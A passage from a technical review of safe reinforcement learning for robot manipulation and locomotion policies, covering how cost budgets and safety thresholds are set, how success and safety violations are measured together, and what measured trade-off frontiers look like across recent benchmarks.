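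They also tried giving the usual model a stricter limit of 18, 15 or 10 to compensate. This lowered the cost but gave a worse balance of reward and safety than their own method. It would also be hard to do in practice, since nobody would know the true limit to subtract a margin from. A weakness of their method is that it assumes people label episodes without mistakes or inconsistencies.

### Limits from standards and hardware

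Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) require each threshold in *SafeVLA-Bench* to come from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark, and they reject thresholds derived from the robots under test. For example, contact counts as excessive above 200 N, a figure adapted from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. Joint torque may not exceed the arm's cap of 87 N·m. The robot may not move a bystander object by more than 5 mm, or tilt something it is carrying by more than 15 degrees.

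This rule removes the weakness in the 20% method because a robot's unsafe behavior no longer loosens its limits. The thresholds are still approximations, which Fan and colleagues describe as stand-ins for use in a simulator, not limits for certifying real hardware.

These thresholds also differ from a cost budget. The 200 N threshold determines which contacts are violations, but not how many a robot may have. In SafeVLA-Bench, a single violation of any rule that applies to the task makes the whole episode unsafe. The benchmark uses this standard to score policies, and someone training a policy with the same thresholds would still have to choose a budget.

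Work on legged robots also separates the physical limits from the budget. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture. While walking, its base has to stay at least 0.67 m above the ground, its body may lean sideways by no more than 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees), and its centre of pressure has to stay between its feet. While crawling, its base and head have to stay below 0.2 m, a limit that starts at 0.3 m and tightens during training. The budget is the allowed probability that the robot breaks these limits at any point in an episode.

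### A budget on the probability of a violation

People who decide what is acceptable may find a probability easier to work with than an average count. A hospital could debate a requirement that no more than 1% of walks include a fall, but to debate a limit of 2.3 violations on average, it would first need to know what counts as a violation.

Mestres and colleagues show how to turn a probability limit into a cost budget. Suppose at most a share δ of episodes may contain a violation, and each violating step costs 1. The probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violating steps, because every episode with a violation contains at least one. So if the expected total cost stays at or below δ, the probability does too. In their version, every safe step lowers the cost by δ divided by the number of steps, and the total has to stay at or below zero.

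For a target of violations in at most 1% of episodes, the equivalent budget is 0.01 violating steps per episode, 1/2,500 of the customary 25. A budget of 1 or more doesn't limit the share of episodes with a violation, since a robot could break one rule in every episode and stay within it. All three budgets that the 20% rule gives SafeVLA are in this range.

The conversion can be much stricter than necessary. If a typical lapse lasts 20 steps, a budget of 0.01 permits lapses in only 0.05% of episodes, one-twentieth of the 1% requested. Limiting the probability directly would avoid this, but Mestres and colleagues found it tended to stall learning, possibly because a signal that depends only on whether an episode was safe gives the algorithm little information. They trained with the cost version instead and added a small incentive to stay away from the edge of the safe range.

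Discounting also weakens the guarantee here. By a formula that Mestres and colleagues derive, the guarantee weakens by a factor of about 30 for a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 500 steps, the length of their humanoid tasks. A target of 1% would then guarantee only that no more than 30% of episodes contain a violation. A stricter budget can restore the original guarantee, but would make the robot more cautious. They report that discounting worked better in practice, and the policies they trained violated the limits far less often than the weaker guarantee allows.

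### Zero budgets

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive budget makes no sense when a violation is a catastrophe, because no catastrophe is acceptable. They accept positive budgets for gradual costs such as battery use or wear, but want a budget of zero for collisions with people. They consider a limit such as 25 a tuning setting that researchers mistake for a safety requirement.

In one test, researchers gave ten existing algorithms a cost limit of 15 instead of 0. On the easier tasks, the robots became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder ones, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly got worse. This fits the flat part of the frontier between success and safety, where a looser budget adds little success.

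A zero budget causes problems for Lagrangian training because the cost can't be negative, so it never falls below the budget and the multiplier never decreases. If the multiplier starts low, the robot may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it starts high, the robot may become permanently overcautious. Paternain and colleagues showed that a suitable multiplier recovers the best policy, but their result assumes that some policy stays strictly under the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

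Wagner and colleagues do not use a multiplier. At each update, their algorithm calculates how much it could lower the cost if it ignored the reward. It then requires a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in their main experiments, and increases the reward as far as that requirement allows. They prove that an idealised version eventually reaches zero cost wherever that is possible, with the highest reward among the policies that achieve it.

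The practical version did not reach zero cost on the hard tasks. The car that drives in circles broke no rules in 99% of episodes, but two robots that had to reach goals among many hazards broke at least one rule in about a third of theirs. Their mean cost was 18, which would still satisfy the limit of 25. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards that operate while the robot is in use.

Without a budget, someone still has to pick the required fraction. When the researchers varied it between 60% and 90%, the policies moved along a nearly straight line from more reward to more safety. Unlike a count of collisions, the fraction has no meaning outside the training algorithm, but 75% worked well on every task they tried.

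### Choosing the budget after training

A policy can also take the budget as an input, alongside the camera images and the instruction. During training, the program draws a different budget for each batch of episodes, gives it to the policy and penalises violations accordingly. The owner can then set the budget once the robot is in the home, for example lowering it when a toddler visits.

The robot with three behaviours from the previous section shows what such a policy has to learn. For a budget d between 2 and 10, it should reach directly with probability (d − 2)/8 and otherwise take the careful detour. When d is below 2, it should take the detour with probability d/2 and otherwise stand still. No single multiplier works for both ranges, because the right value is 0.0125 in the upper range and 0.4 in the lower one. Training therefore needs a multiplier that also depends on the budget.

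Another version gives the policy the budget remaining in the current episode. A robot that starts with a budget of 4 has 1 left after three violations, and might then switch to the careful route. This limits violations within each episode, which addresses the rare bad episodes that an average permits. It resembles the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, in which the policy receives a multiplier that keeps changing after training.

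If a policy took the budget as an input, one training run could replace a sweep such as SafeVLA's, which needed a separate policy for each setting, and could cover many more points on the curve. But that policy would have to perform well at all of these budgets, and there is little reason to trust it outside the range it was trained on. Researchers would also have to count the actual violations at each setting, since a robot given a budget of 2 won't necessarily cause only two. SafeVLA and SafeDojo both fix the budget before training, so a stricter robot would require retraining.

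## How are success and safety measured together?

Researchers measure success and safety together by recording, for every episode, whether the robot completed the task and whether it broke a safety rule. Whether safety appears to reduce performance can depend on whether they count unsafe completions as successes. For example, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA, on pairs of recorded successes, one safe and one unsafe, so that it would favour the safe kind. Its success rate on a set of tabletop tasks fell from 99.5% to 98.7%, but the share of episodes in which it completed the task without breaking any rule rose from 85.0% to 90.5%.

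### Four kinds of episode

Many benchmarks check for success by looking only at where the objects end up. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, studied household chores scored this way and argue that the scores reveal little about safety and can exaggerate performance. A robot that sweeps a salt shaker off the counter while putting a bottle away still passes the check. Recording broken rules separately gives four possible outcomes:

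| | No rule broken | At least one rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | Safe success | Unsafe success |
| **Task not completed** | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |

For N episodes, let Sᵢ be 1 if the robot completes the task in episode i and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if it breaks at least one rule. Then:

safe success rate = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

unsafe success rate = (1/N) Σ SᵢVᵢ

unsafe failure rate = (1/N) Σ (1 − Sᵢ)Vᵢ

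The ordinary success rate is the sum of the safe and unsafe success rates. The violation rate is the sum of the unsafe success and unsafe failure rates.

Many papers report only the overall success rate s and violation rate v, which are not enough to work out the safe success rate. The safe success rate can be as low as s − v (or zero, if that is negative) and as high as the smaller of s and 1 − v. A robot with an 80% success rate and a 30% violation rate could be completing anywhere from 50% to 70% of its tasks safely.

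### Successes that break a rule

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 simulated tasks in which the most direct way to reach the goal is unsafe. In one, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on the can. If it moves the can straight away, the bottle falls, but the can still reaches the plate and an ordinary check records a success. The researchers confirmed that every task also has a safe solution. They kept the simulation running for five seconds after each success to detect objects that slid or fell late.

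Four pretrained policies, given no further training on these tasks, succeeded in 33.74% of episodes on average, but did so safely in only 9.84%. In 23.90% of episodes, they succeeded while breaking a rule, so about 71% of successes were unsafe. The overall violation rate was 69.66%, so another 45.8% of episodes were unsafe failures. The tasks contain traps by design, so these figures don't estimate how often a robot would do harm in ordinary chores.

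Fan and colleagues instead left two widely used benchmarks unchanged, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), and scored the robots' recorded movements afterwards. They evaluated 24 policies, three of them on both benchmarks. Fifteen of the tabletop policies had success rates above 90%, yet they broke a rule in 18–28% of their episodes. On the kitchen tasks, 38–56% of each policy's successful episodes were unsafe.

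One of these ranges is calculated over all episodes and the other over only successful ones. Among successful episodes, about 20% were unsafe on average in the tabletop tasks, compared with 46% in the kitchen.

Unsafe successes also occurred on a real, low-cost robot arm. In 40 attempts to put a packaged item in a box, the arm succeeded 26 times, but in four of those the item slipped or fell from the gripper before the intended release and still ended up in the box. One of the researchers judged this from video and checked only two of the benchmark's eight kinds of rule.

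The kitchen results show how much the choice of measure matters. Fan and colleagues tested five of the policies on the same tasks and starting positions, for 900 episodes each. The safe success rates below come from subtracting unsafe successes from all successes.

| Policy | Success rate | Violation rate | Unsafe success rate | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 48.0% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
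| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 49.0% | 24.6% | 29.0% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 48.8% | 30.4% | 33.7% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 51.1% | 31.1% | 37.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 44.2% |

More capable robots look more dangerous if we count only unsafe successes, equally safe if we compare violation rates, and safer if we compare safe success rates. In a household that gives the robot a fixed number of chores, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would break a rule about as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 and safely finish almost twice as many chores, so it is hard to call this a trade-off between success and safety.

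The unsafe success rate is a poor measure on its own because a policy can lower it by failing more often. π0, an older model from Physical Intelligence, had the lowest unsafe success rate in the kitchen (12.3%), but it also had the lowest success rate (32.4%), and another 43.6% of its episodes were unsafe failures. Similarly, when Luo and colleagues added a warning about the specific hazard to each instruction, the unsafe success rate fell from 23.90% to 16.11%, but the safe success rate also fell, from 9.84% to 5.91%, and the violation rate rose slightly.

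Some unsafe successes may be due to the task or the rule. On the kitchen task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode by every policy broke at least one rule. It may be that none of the policies has learned to do the task gently enough, or the limit may be too strict for reaching into a drawer. Either way, a benchmark with many such tasks makes all policies look less safe.

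### How often, how long and how badly

The four outcomes do not distinguish a light knock from a hard blow. Cumulative cost and severity add some of this detail, but each involves choices that affect the results.

When each violating step has a cost of 1, cumulative cost mostly reflects how long violations last. Fan and colleagues measured these durations on the tabletop tasks, which run at 20 steps per second. In a typical episode with excessive contact force, the longest spike lasted one step. In a typical episode where the robot pushed a bystander object more than 5 mm out of place, the object stayed displaced for 42 consecutive steps. The displacement would therefore add dozens of times as much cost as the impact, even if the impact did more damage. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem for three of SafeVLA's five rules by counting each event once, but this ignores how long a robot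 keeps leaning on something.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) penalizes risk as well as violations. It defines a warning margin around each limit, for example around a hot surface, and the cost grows as the robot moves deeper into the margin. A policy can therefore have a positive cumulative cost without breaking any rule, so these costs can't be compared with SafeVLA's counts. The paper also records the time spent in the margins. In one episode, a robot lifted a pot successfully and crossed a hard limit only briefly, but it spent 62% of the time too close to at least one hazard.

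For severity, Fan and colleagues measure how far the robot went past a limit:

severity = min(1, (measured value − limit) / (severe level − limit))

The severity is zero if the robot stays within the limit. For contact force, the limit is 200 N and the severe level is 400 N, so a contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and anything from 400 N upwards scores 1. Each episode's score is its worst violation, and the reported figure is the average over all episodes. In the kitchen, π0 had the highest average (0.318) despite having the fewest unsafe successes. This is partly because it broke rules in more episodes than most policies, and partly because its violations were worse. Its average over only the unsafe episodes was about 0.57, compared with 0.40 for π0.5.

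The severe levels are rules of thumb, set at twice each limit, so a score of 0.5 for tilting a cup doesn't represent the same harm as 0.5 for hitting a cabinet.

Measured safety depends heavily on the limits chosen. With a force limit of 100 N instead of 200 N, the share of kitchen successes that were unsafe would rise from 46% to 71%, and with a limit of 500 N it would fall to 26%. Counting a force violation only if it lasts for at least two steps would remove 64% of force violations on the tabletop. Policies' rankings changed less than their rates. Fan and colleagues tried six moderate changes to the limits and compared the policies on each measure. In the 57 comparisons where a change affected any score, the top policy stayed the same in 39. A statement such as "this robot is safe in 80% of episodes" therefore means little unless the limits are given, though a statement that one robot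 is safer than another depends somewhat less on them.

### Robots that look safe because they do nothing

Judged by violation rate or cumulative cost alone, a robot that never moves looks perfectly safe.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, built a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks that separates robots that act safely from robots that hardly act. They call an episode engaged once any part of the robot's arm touches an object that matters to the task, and they don't count violations from before that moment. The violation rate is then a product:

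violation rate = share of episodes engaged × violation rate among engaged episodes

The paper tested three VLAs as released and again after fine-tuning on successful, safe demonstrations. The released models completed at most 1.8% of tasks but appeared safe, breaking no rule in 78–83% of episodes. In between half and four-fifths of those safe episodes, the robot never touched a relevant object. The safe success rates below come from the paper's episode counts.

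| Policy | Engaged episodes | Violation rate when engaged | Overall violation rate | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as released | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| π0, as released | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% | 27.0% |
| SmolVLA, as released | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 7.5% |

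The overall violation rate of SmolVLA, a small open model, more than doubled after training on safe demonstrations. The model touched things far more often, though it broke rules in a smaller share of the episodes in which it touched anything. The same happened with π0. Which rate matters depends on the use. A household with a robot that tries every task would experience the higher overall rate.

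The engaged rate, or the violation rate when the robot engages with the task, is an imperfect correction because it depends on the mix of tasks. About a quarter of the episodes involve taking an object out of a cluttered group, and no policy broke a rule on those tasks. Fine-tuning made SmolVLA engage with them much more often, which lowered its overall engaged rate. When those tasks are excluded, fine-tuning barely changed SmolVLA's engaged rate, from 61% to 58%, but lowered π0.5's from 61% to 29% and π0's from 51% to 35%. A robot could also lower its engaged rate by touching an object lightly and then stopping, so the rate should be reported with a success rate.

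Inaction doesn't distort every benchmark. Fan and colleagues found that in 70 of their 81 combinations of policy and task group, the robot made contact with something in every episode. In the other 11, at most 7.2% of episodes involved no contact, and leaving those episodes out changed the share of safe episodes by no more than 3.8 percentage points. Failed episodes also broke rules more often than successful ones (58% versus 22%), so failure was not a sign of caution.

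Lyu and colleagues also found that weak robots were usually more dangerous. They tested four policies on 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

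The best policy, a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT, broke a rule in 21% of episodes, and the weakest, a behaviour-cloning policy called ACT, did so in 49%. Among failed episodes, 29% were unsafe for OpenVLA-OFT and 54% for ACT. The results probably differ from ManiGuard's because ACT evidently still moves around among the hazards, while a model that has never practised ManiGuard's tasks often fails to reach the objects at all. Low capability can make a robot look either safer or less safe, and the violation rate alone isn't enough to tell which kind of failure occurred.

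### Comparing success rates between papers

Papers also differ in what they call success. Zhang and colleagues count any completed task as a success, however many rules the robot broke. *ShieldVLA* counts an episode as a success only if the robot reaches the goal with no violations, and by this definition SafeVLA succeeds in 34% of fetching episodes.

The constraint's effect on success can't be measured by comparing that 34% with the 60.5% that Zhang and colleagues report for FLaRe, the version trained without a safety constraint. FLaRe's figure includes unsafe successes, and it averaged about 43 violations per episode on fetching, so its success rate would probably be much lower if only safe successes counted. The same problem could arise with LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark that also makes safety a condition of success, according to Fan and colleagues.

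Simulated violation rates are also a poor guide to real ones. Peng and colleagues ran three fine-tuned policies on a real arm and in matching simulated scenes, with 30 episodes in each of twelve settings. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.91 for success rate and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for violation rate. The physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real episodes while software judged the simulated ones, which may partly explain the low correlation. Even so, a violation rate measured in simulation is weak evidence of how often the same robot would break rules in a home.

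### What a paper needs to report

For readers to be able to judge a trade-off between success and safety, a paper needs to report:

- the share of episodes with each of the four outcomes, and whether "success" includes unsafe successes
- the safety rules and their limits, and whether cost accrues per step or per event
- the mean cumulative cost, the cost budget if there is one, and some measure of severity if violations differ much in harm
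- how often the robot engages with the task, and its violation rate in those episodes
- the same figures for an unconstrained policy with the same starting model and tasks
- the number of episodes and training runs, and how much the results vary between runs

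## What do measured success-versus-violation frontiers look like?

Experiments that vary a budget or a penalty produce three patterns. As the constraint tightens, success or reward either barely changes over a range of settings and then falls sharply, falls steadily from the start, or follows no clear curve. Few of these experiments cover more than four settings, and nearly all are run in simulation. The pattern often depends as much on the training algorithm as on the task.

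### Frontiers and scatter plots

To measure a frontier, researchers have to train the same robot on the same task several times, changing only the budget or the penalty, and record both success and violations. Most papers instead train several algorithms at one setting each, so their plots have the same two axes, but the points differ by algorithm rather than by budget.

The Safety Gym experiments that Ray and colleagues published in 2019 set this pattern. They trained robots without constraints, with a Lagrange multiplier, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep every training update within the limit. The unconstrained robots earned the most reward and had the most safety violations. The Lagrangian robots came close to the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode but earned much less reward, and CPO usually exceeded the limit. The results showed that reward and safety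 conflict in these tasks, but because the experiments used only one limit, they couldn't show how fast reward falls as the limit tightens.

Wagner and colleagues provide a recent example on Safety-Gymnasium. They trained their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, alongside ten existing ones, and gave the existing ones a cost limit of zero. In one task, a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards. These are seven of the eleven results, averaged over five training runs:

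| Algorithm | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | −2.1 | 8.5 |
| CPO | −0.9 | 13 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.3 | 16 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.6 | 54 |
| FOCOPS | 6.0 | 86 |
| CUP | 6.1 | 110 |

These points resemble the ideal concave curve. Reward rises by about 0.44 per unit of cost from the first row to SB-TRPO, and by about 0.04 from SB-TRPO to the last row. But six of the seven algorithms had the same cost limit of zero, so the spread in cost mostly reflects how far each one exceeded it. Results also varied widely between training runs. For example, FOCOPS had a reward of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 5.3, and a cost of 86 with a standard deviation of 49.

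A scatter plot gives a lower bound on the frontier, because the best policy at a given violation rate must succeed at least as often as a random mix of any two plotted policies with that average rate. But the plot doesn't show how much task success a particular robot would lose under a tighter safety limit.

The same problem arises with VLAs. *SafeDojo* compares seven methods on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tabletop tasks with added obstacles. Averaged over the 16 tasks with an obstacle near the target, the starting model succeeded in 52% of episodes and collided in 36%. AEGIS, the runtime filter that *VLSA* proposes, cut collisions to 19% but lowered success to 32%. SafeDojo's own policy succeeded in 65% of episodes and collided in 27%. The other four methods did worse than SafeDojo on both measures, so the frontier has only two points, AEGIS and SafeDojo. Using each of them in a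 random half of episodes would give 48% success and 23% collisions. A single policy with the same collision rate and higher success may exist, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### Tightening a limit from 15 to 0

Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the existing algorithms with a limit of 15, which gives two points per algorithm on the same task. In the task below, a car earns reward by driving fast around a circle and commits a violation by leaving a marked area. Safe reward is the average reward, counting every episode with a violation as zero.

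| Algorithm | Safe episodes, limit 15 | Safe episodes, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 | Safe reward, limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 44% | 81% | 6.8 | 11 |
| RCPO | 61% | 90% | 9.4 | 10 |
| CPO | 54% | 99% | 8.3 | 0.96 |
| C-TRPO | 69% | 97% | 11 | 0.54 |

For TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, which both use a Lagrange multiplier, tightening the limit from 15 to zero made many more episodes safe without lowering safe reward. But safe reward counts only safe episodes, so it rises automatically when more episodes are safe. Dividing it by the share of safe episodes gives a rough measure of the reward per safe episode, which fell by about 12% for TRPO-Lagrangian (from 15.5 to 13.6) and 28% for RCPO (from 15.4 to 11.1). CPO and C-TRPO also earned 15 to 16 per safe episode with a limit of 15, but 1 or less with a limit of zero.

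On the same task, tightening the limit by the same amount reduced safe reward slightly for the two Lagrangian algorithms but sharply for CPO and C-TRPO. With the looser limit, safe reward was about nine times higher for CPO and about twenty times higher for C-TRPO. Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that a looser limit adds little reward on easier tasks therefore holds here only for the Lagrangian algorithms.

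The sharp drop in reward at high safety is mostly a failure of training. SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 7.5 with 99% of its episodes safe, so a policy as safe as CPO's could earn nearly eight times as much. When a robot exceeds its cost limit, CPO and C-TRPO ignore reward and take the step that reduces cost fastest, and with a limit of zero the robot is over it most of the time. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the direction that would raise reward fastest. For CPO and C-TRPO the angle was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the updates did nothing for reward or reduced it. For SB-TRPO it was mostly 60 to 70 degrees.

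The gentle slope is also misleading, because neither Lagrangian algorithm met the limit of zero. Their mean costs were 18 and 13, compared with about 1 for CPO. A limit will seem to reduce task performance only slightly when an algorithm only partly meets it.

The conflict is sharper in simulated locomotion when the robot earns reward for speed and breaks a rule by going too fast. In one such swimming task, at most 1% of episodes were free of violations under the limit of 15, with any of the four algorithms. With a limit of zero, the share ranged from 33% to 99%. Under the limit of 15, the robots probably used up their allowance in every episode because each violating step also earned reward.

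### Reward that falls from the start

SB-TRPO has no cost budget. Instead, it requires each update to achieve a set fraction of the possible cost reduction, and varying that fraction gave the nearly straight line between reward and safety described earlier. Along a straight line, the first improvement in safety reduces reward as much as an equal improvement later.

Results for a variant of SB-TRPO, which adds a learned estimate of future reward and cost, give a sense of the price. Wagner and colleagues raised the required fraction from 75% to 80% and got these changes:

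| Task | Safe episodes | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| Car driving to a goal | 40% → 62% | 5.9 → 2.3 |
| Simpler robot driving to a goal | 51% → 69% | 5.0 → 1.7 |
| Car driving in a circle | 96% → 99% | 10.2 → 8.0 |
| Swimming under a speed limit | 100% → 98% | 0.7 → 18 |

In the first task, reward per safe episode fell from about 15 to about 4, so the car did far less in the episodes it completed safely. The last row shows the opposite trend, but its reward of 18 has a standard deviation of 35 over five training runs, so it is weak evidence.

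Required fractions of 60% to 90% may cover only a short stretch of the curve, and a concave curve can look straight over a short stretch. The ideal curve would be flattest near an unconstrained robot, and none of these policies was close to that.

Hazra and colleagues found a flat stretch at the safe end of the frontier. Raising α, the cap on their bonus for staying under the cost limit, from 0.1 to 0.5 made two running robots comply with the limit, though they earned less reward. Raising it further did not significantly improve compliance. Someone who tested only values above 0.5 would therefore conclude that α hardly matters.

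Hazra and colleagues also varied the cost limit itself on two tasks with goals and hazards, and the trained policies stayed within the limit over the whole range. They did this to show that the algorithm adapts to different limits, and they don't work out how much reward was lost each time the limit was tightened.

### When safety improves and the task stops

In some comparisons, the safest robots no longer complete their tasks. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies robots that can't observe the safety cost. People drove simulated robots by keyboard to produce 40 demonstrations of each task without breaking any rules, and the robots had to infer from these what to avoid. The paper's algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates how likely a situation is to belong to the demonstrations and lowers the value it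 assigns to acting in unfamiliar ones.

In the hardest case for reward, a car must press a button among moving and stationary hazards. Moving away from the target reduces reward, so a negative total means the car made no useful progress.

| Policy | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint (SAC) | 19.5 | 299 |
| ICRL, which learns a constraint from demonstrations | 0.3 | 222 |
| SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations | 0.1 | 98 |
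| SafeQIL | −3.8 | 70 |
| VICRL, which learns a range of possible constraints | −14.1 | 35 |
| Human driver | 14.1 | 0 |

VICRL cut cost by 88% but stopped solving the task. Papadopoulos and Vouros write that SafeQIL avoids this collapse, but that seems too favorable because its reward is also below zero. Even ICRL, which cut cost by only a quarter, lost almost all of the reward.

The human drivers earned 72% of the unconstrained reward with no violations, so the true frontier is far above the learned policies, which alone would suggest that almost any caution ruins this task. People may have seen more of the scene than the robot's sensors detect, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair. In another task, where the car pushes a box, the drivers earned a reward of 7.5 with no violations, while the unconstrained robot earned 1.5 with a safety cost of 245. So a learned policy can be far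 below the frontier even without a constraint.

Only the circle task has points that look like a real trade-off. The unconstrained robot earned a reward of 58.8 at a cost of 392, SafeQIL 27.1 at a cost of 29, VICRL 26.3 at a cost of 5, and the human drivers 24.3 at no cost. SafeQIL, VICRL and the human drivers all earned about 25, so it is plausible that driving inside the boundary earns a bit less than half as much as ignoring it. Each unit of cost removed lowered reward by about 0.09 between the unconstrained robot and SafeQIL, and by about 0.1 between SafeQIL and the human drivers. So here too reward falls at a steady rate, though no good policy has a cost between 29 and 392 to confirm it.

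These results come from three training runs per method, with 40 test episodes each. SafeQIL's cost on the button task was 70 with a standard deviation of 73, so the results are too variable to show whether SafeQIL or VICRL was safer there.

### Fixed penalties and a moving multiplier

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the few penalty comparisons on a VLA. They trained SafeVLA's starting model with several constant penalty weights and compared the results with those from a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training. The policy trained with the multiplier stayed within the cost limit and succeeded more often than any fixed-penalty policy that also met the limit.

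They give exact numbers for one fixed-penalty policy, FLaRe-RS. Each cell has the success rate followed by the mean cumulative cost:

| Task | No penalty (FLaRe) | Fixed penalty (FLaRe-RS) | Moving multiplier (SafeVLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick-up | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Fetching | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

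The fixed penalty cut cost by about 60% on navigation and fetching, but lowered success by 7 and 15.5 percentage points, respectively. On pick-up it changed almost nothing. SafeVLA has higher success and lower cost than FLaRe-RS on all three tasks, so the fixed-penalty policies are well inside the frontier. Comparing only the first two columns would therefore overstate how much success a policy must lose to become safer on fetching.

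Theory predicts some gap, because a constant penalty weight can reach only the corners of a frontier. But the corners of a large model's frontier should lie close together, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap on fetching. Differences during training may matter more, since a constant penalty can't be strict early and relax later. SafeVLA's safety cost on navigation usually fell below its limit within about a million steps, and most of the 15 million training steps went into raising success while the cost stayed there.

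A fixed weight can also work better if it applies only to cost above the budget. The robot from earlier can reach directly (90% success, cost 10), take a careful detour (80% success, cost 2) or stand still, and its budget is 4. If it loses 0.1 for each unit by which its average cost exceeds 4, always reaching directly scores 0.90 − 0.6 = 0.30, and always taking the detour scores 0.80. The ideal mix of 25% direct reaches and 75% detours has an average cost of exactly 4, so it loses nothing and scores 0.825. Hazra and colleagues, whose algorithm uses a smoothed version of this penalty, prove that such a weight gives the constrained optimum as long as it is at least as large as the ideal multiplier. In this example, any weight above 0.0125 works. A penalty on all cost would need a different weight for nearly every corner of the frontier.

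Zhang and colleagues also swapped SafeVLA's training rule for two other kinds of Lagrangian update. The results indicate how much a measured point can move when the algorithm changes slightly:

| Update rule | Navigation | Pick-up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 84.9%, 3.3 | 92.8%, 1.7 | 67.3%, 8.0 |
| PID Lagrangian | 85.9%, 1.6 | 86.2%, 2.3 | 63.5%, 8.3 |

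On navigation, the safety cost varied between 1.6 and 3.3, and on pick-up it varied sixfold. The policy with the highest cost on pick-up also had the lowest success, which is the opposite of a trade-off. These differences are as large as the gap between neighbouring budgets in SafeVLA's sweep. With about 200 test episodes per task, a success rate near 86% also has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A small drop in success at the strictest budget is therefore hard to distinguish from noise.

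### SafeDojo's inverted U

The starting value of the Lagrange multiplier (the safety weight) changes both the ordinary and the safe success rates on SafeDojo's task of moving a bowl past an obstacle. A separate experiment on the same task tests a fourth starting value, 0.3, in addition to the three in the sweep.

| Starting weight | Success rate | Safe success rate | Share of successes that were safe |
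|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% | 72% |

Success rose and then fell as the weight increased, whereas on the ideal curve a larger weight can never raise success. The share of successes without a collision did not increase, even though a larger weight should make the robot safer. All four settings improved on the starting model, which succeeded in 20% of episodes and succeeded safely in 10%.

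The researchers attribute the effect of the starting weight to the short training. The starting weight affects which attempts the robot learns from early on, which in turn affects the final policy. The ideal curve assumes that training finds the best policy for each weight, however long it takes. Learning a policy and a multiplier together in a large neural network is a non-convex problem, so different starting points can lead to different results.

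The update rule makes this worse for a weight that starts too high. With SafeDojo's step size and budget, the weight can rise by up to 0.04 per update but fall by at most 0.01. After 20 updates, the fewest the researchers used, a weight that started at 0.6 would still be at least 0.4, twice the best starting value.

Another reason is that, before each update, the training program rescales the rewards and costs of 16 attempts to have the same spread. If all 16 attempts are nearly free of collisions, with predicted costs between 0.01 and 0.02, the rescaling makes these tiny differences as large as the difference between a crash and a clean run. A weight of 0.6 then keeps pushing the policy toward the attempts with the lowest predicted cost even when almost no danger is left. In the ideal version, the penalty is the weight times the actual cost, so it shrinks as collisions disappear. The paper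 doesn't include this explanation, but it follows from the formulas.

The rising half of the curve also has a physical explanation, since a robot that bumps into the obstacle may lose its grip or push the bowl away. The sweep reports success, safe success and episode length but not the collision rate for each weight, so it isn't a full success-versus-violation curve, and it is hard to know how much collisions contributed.

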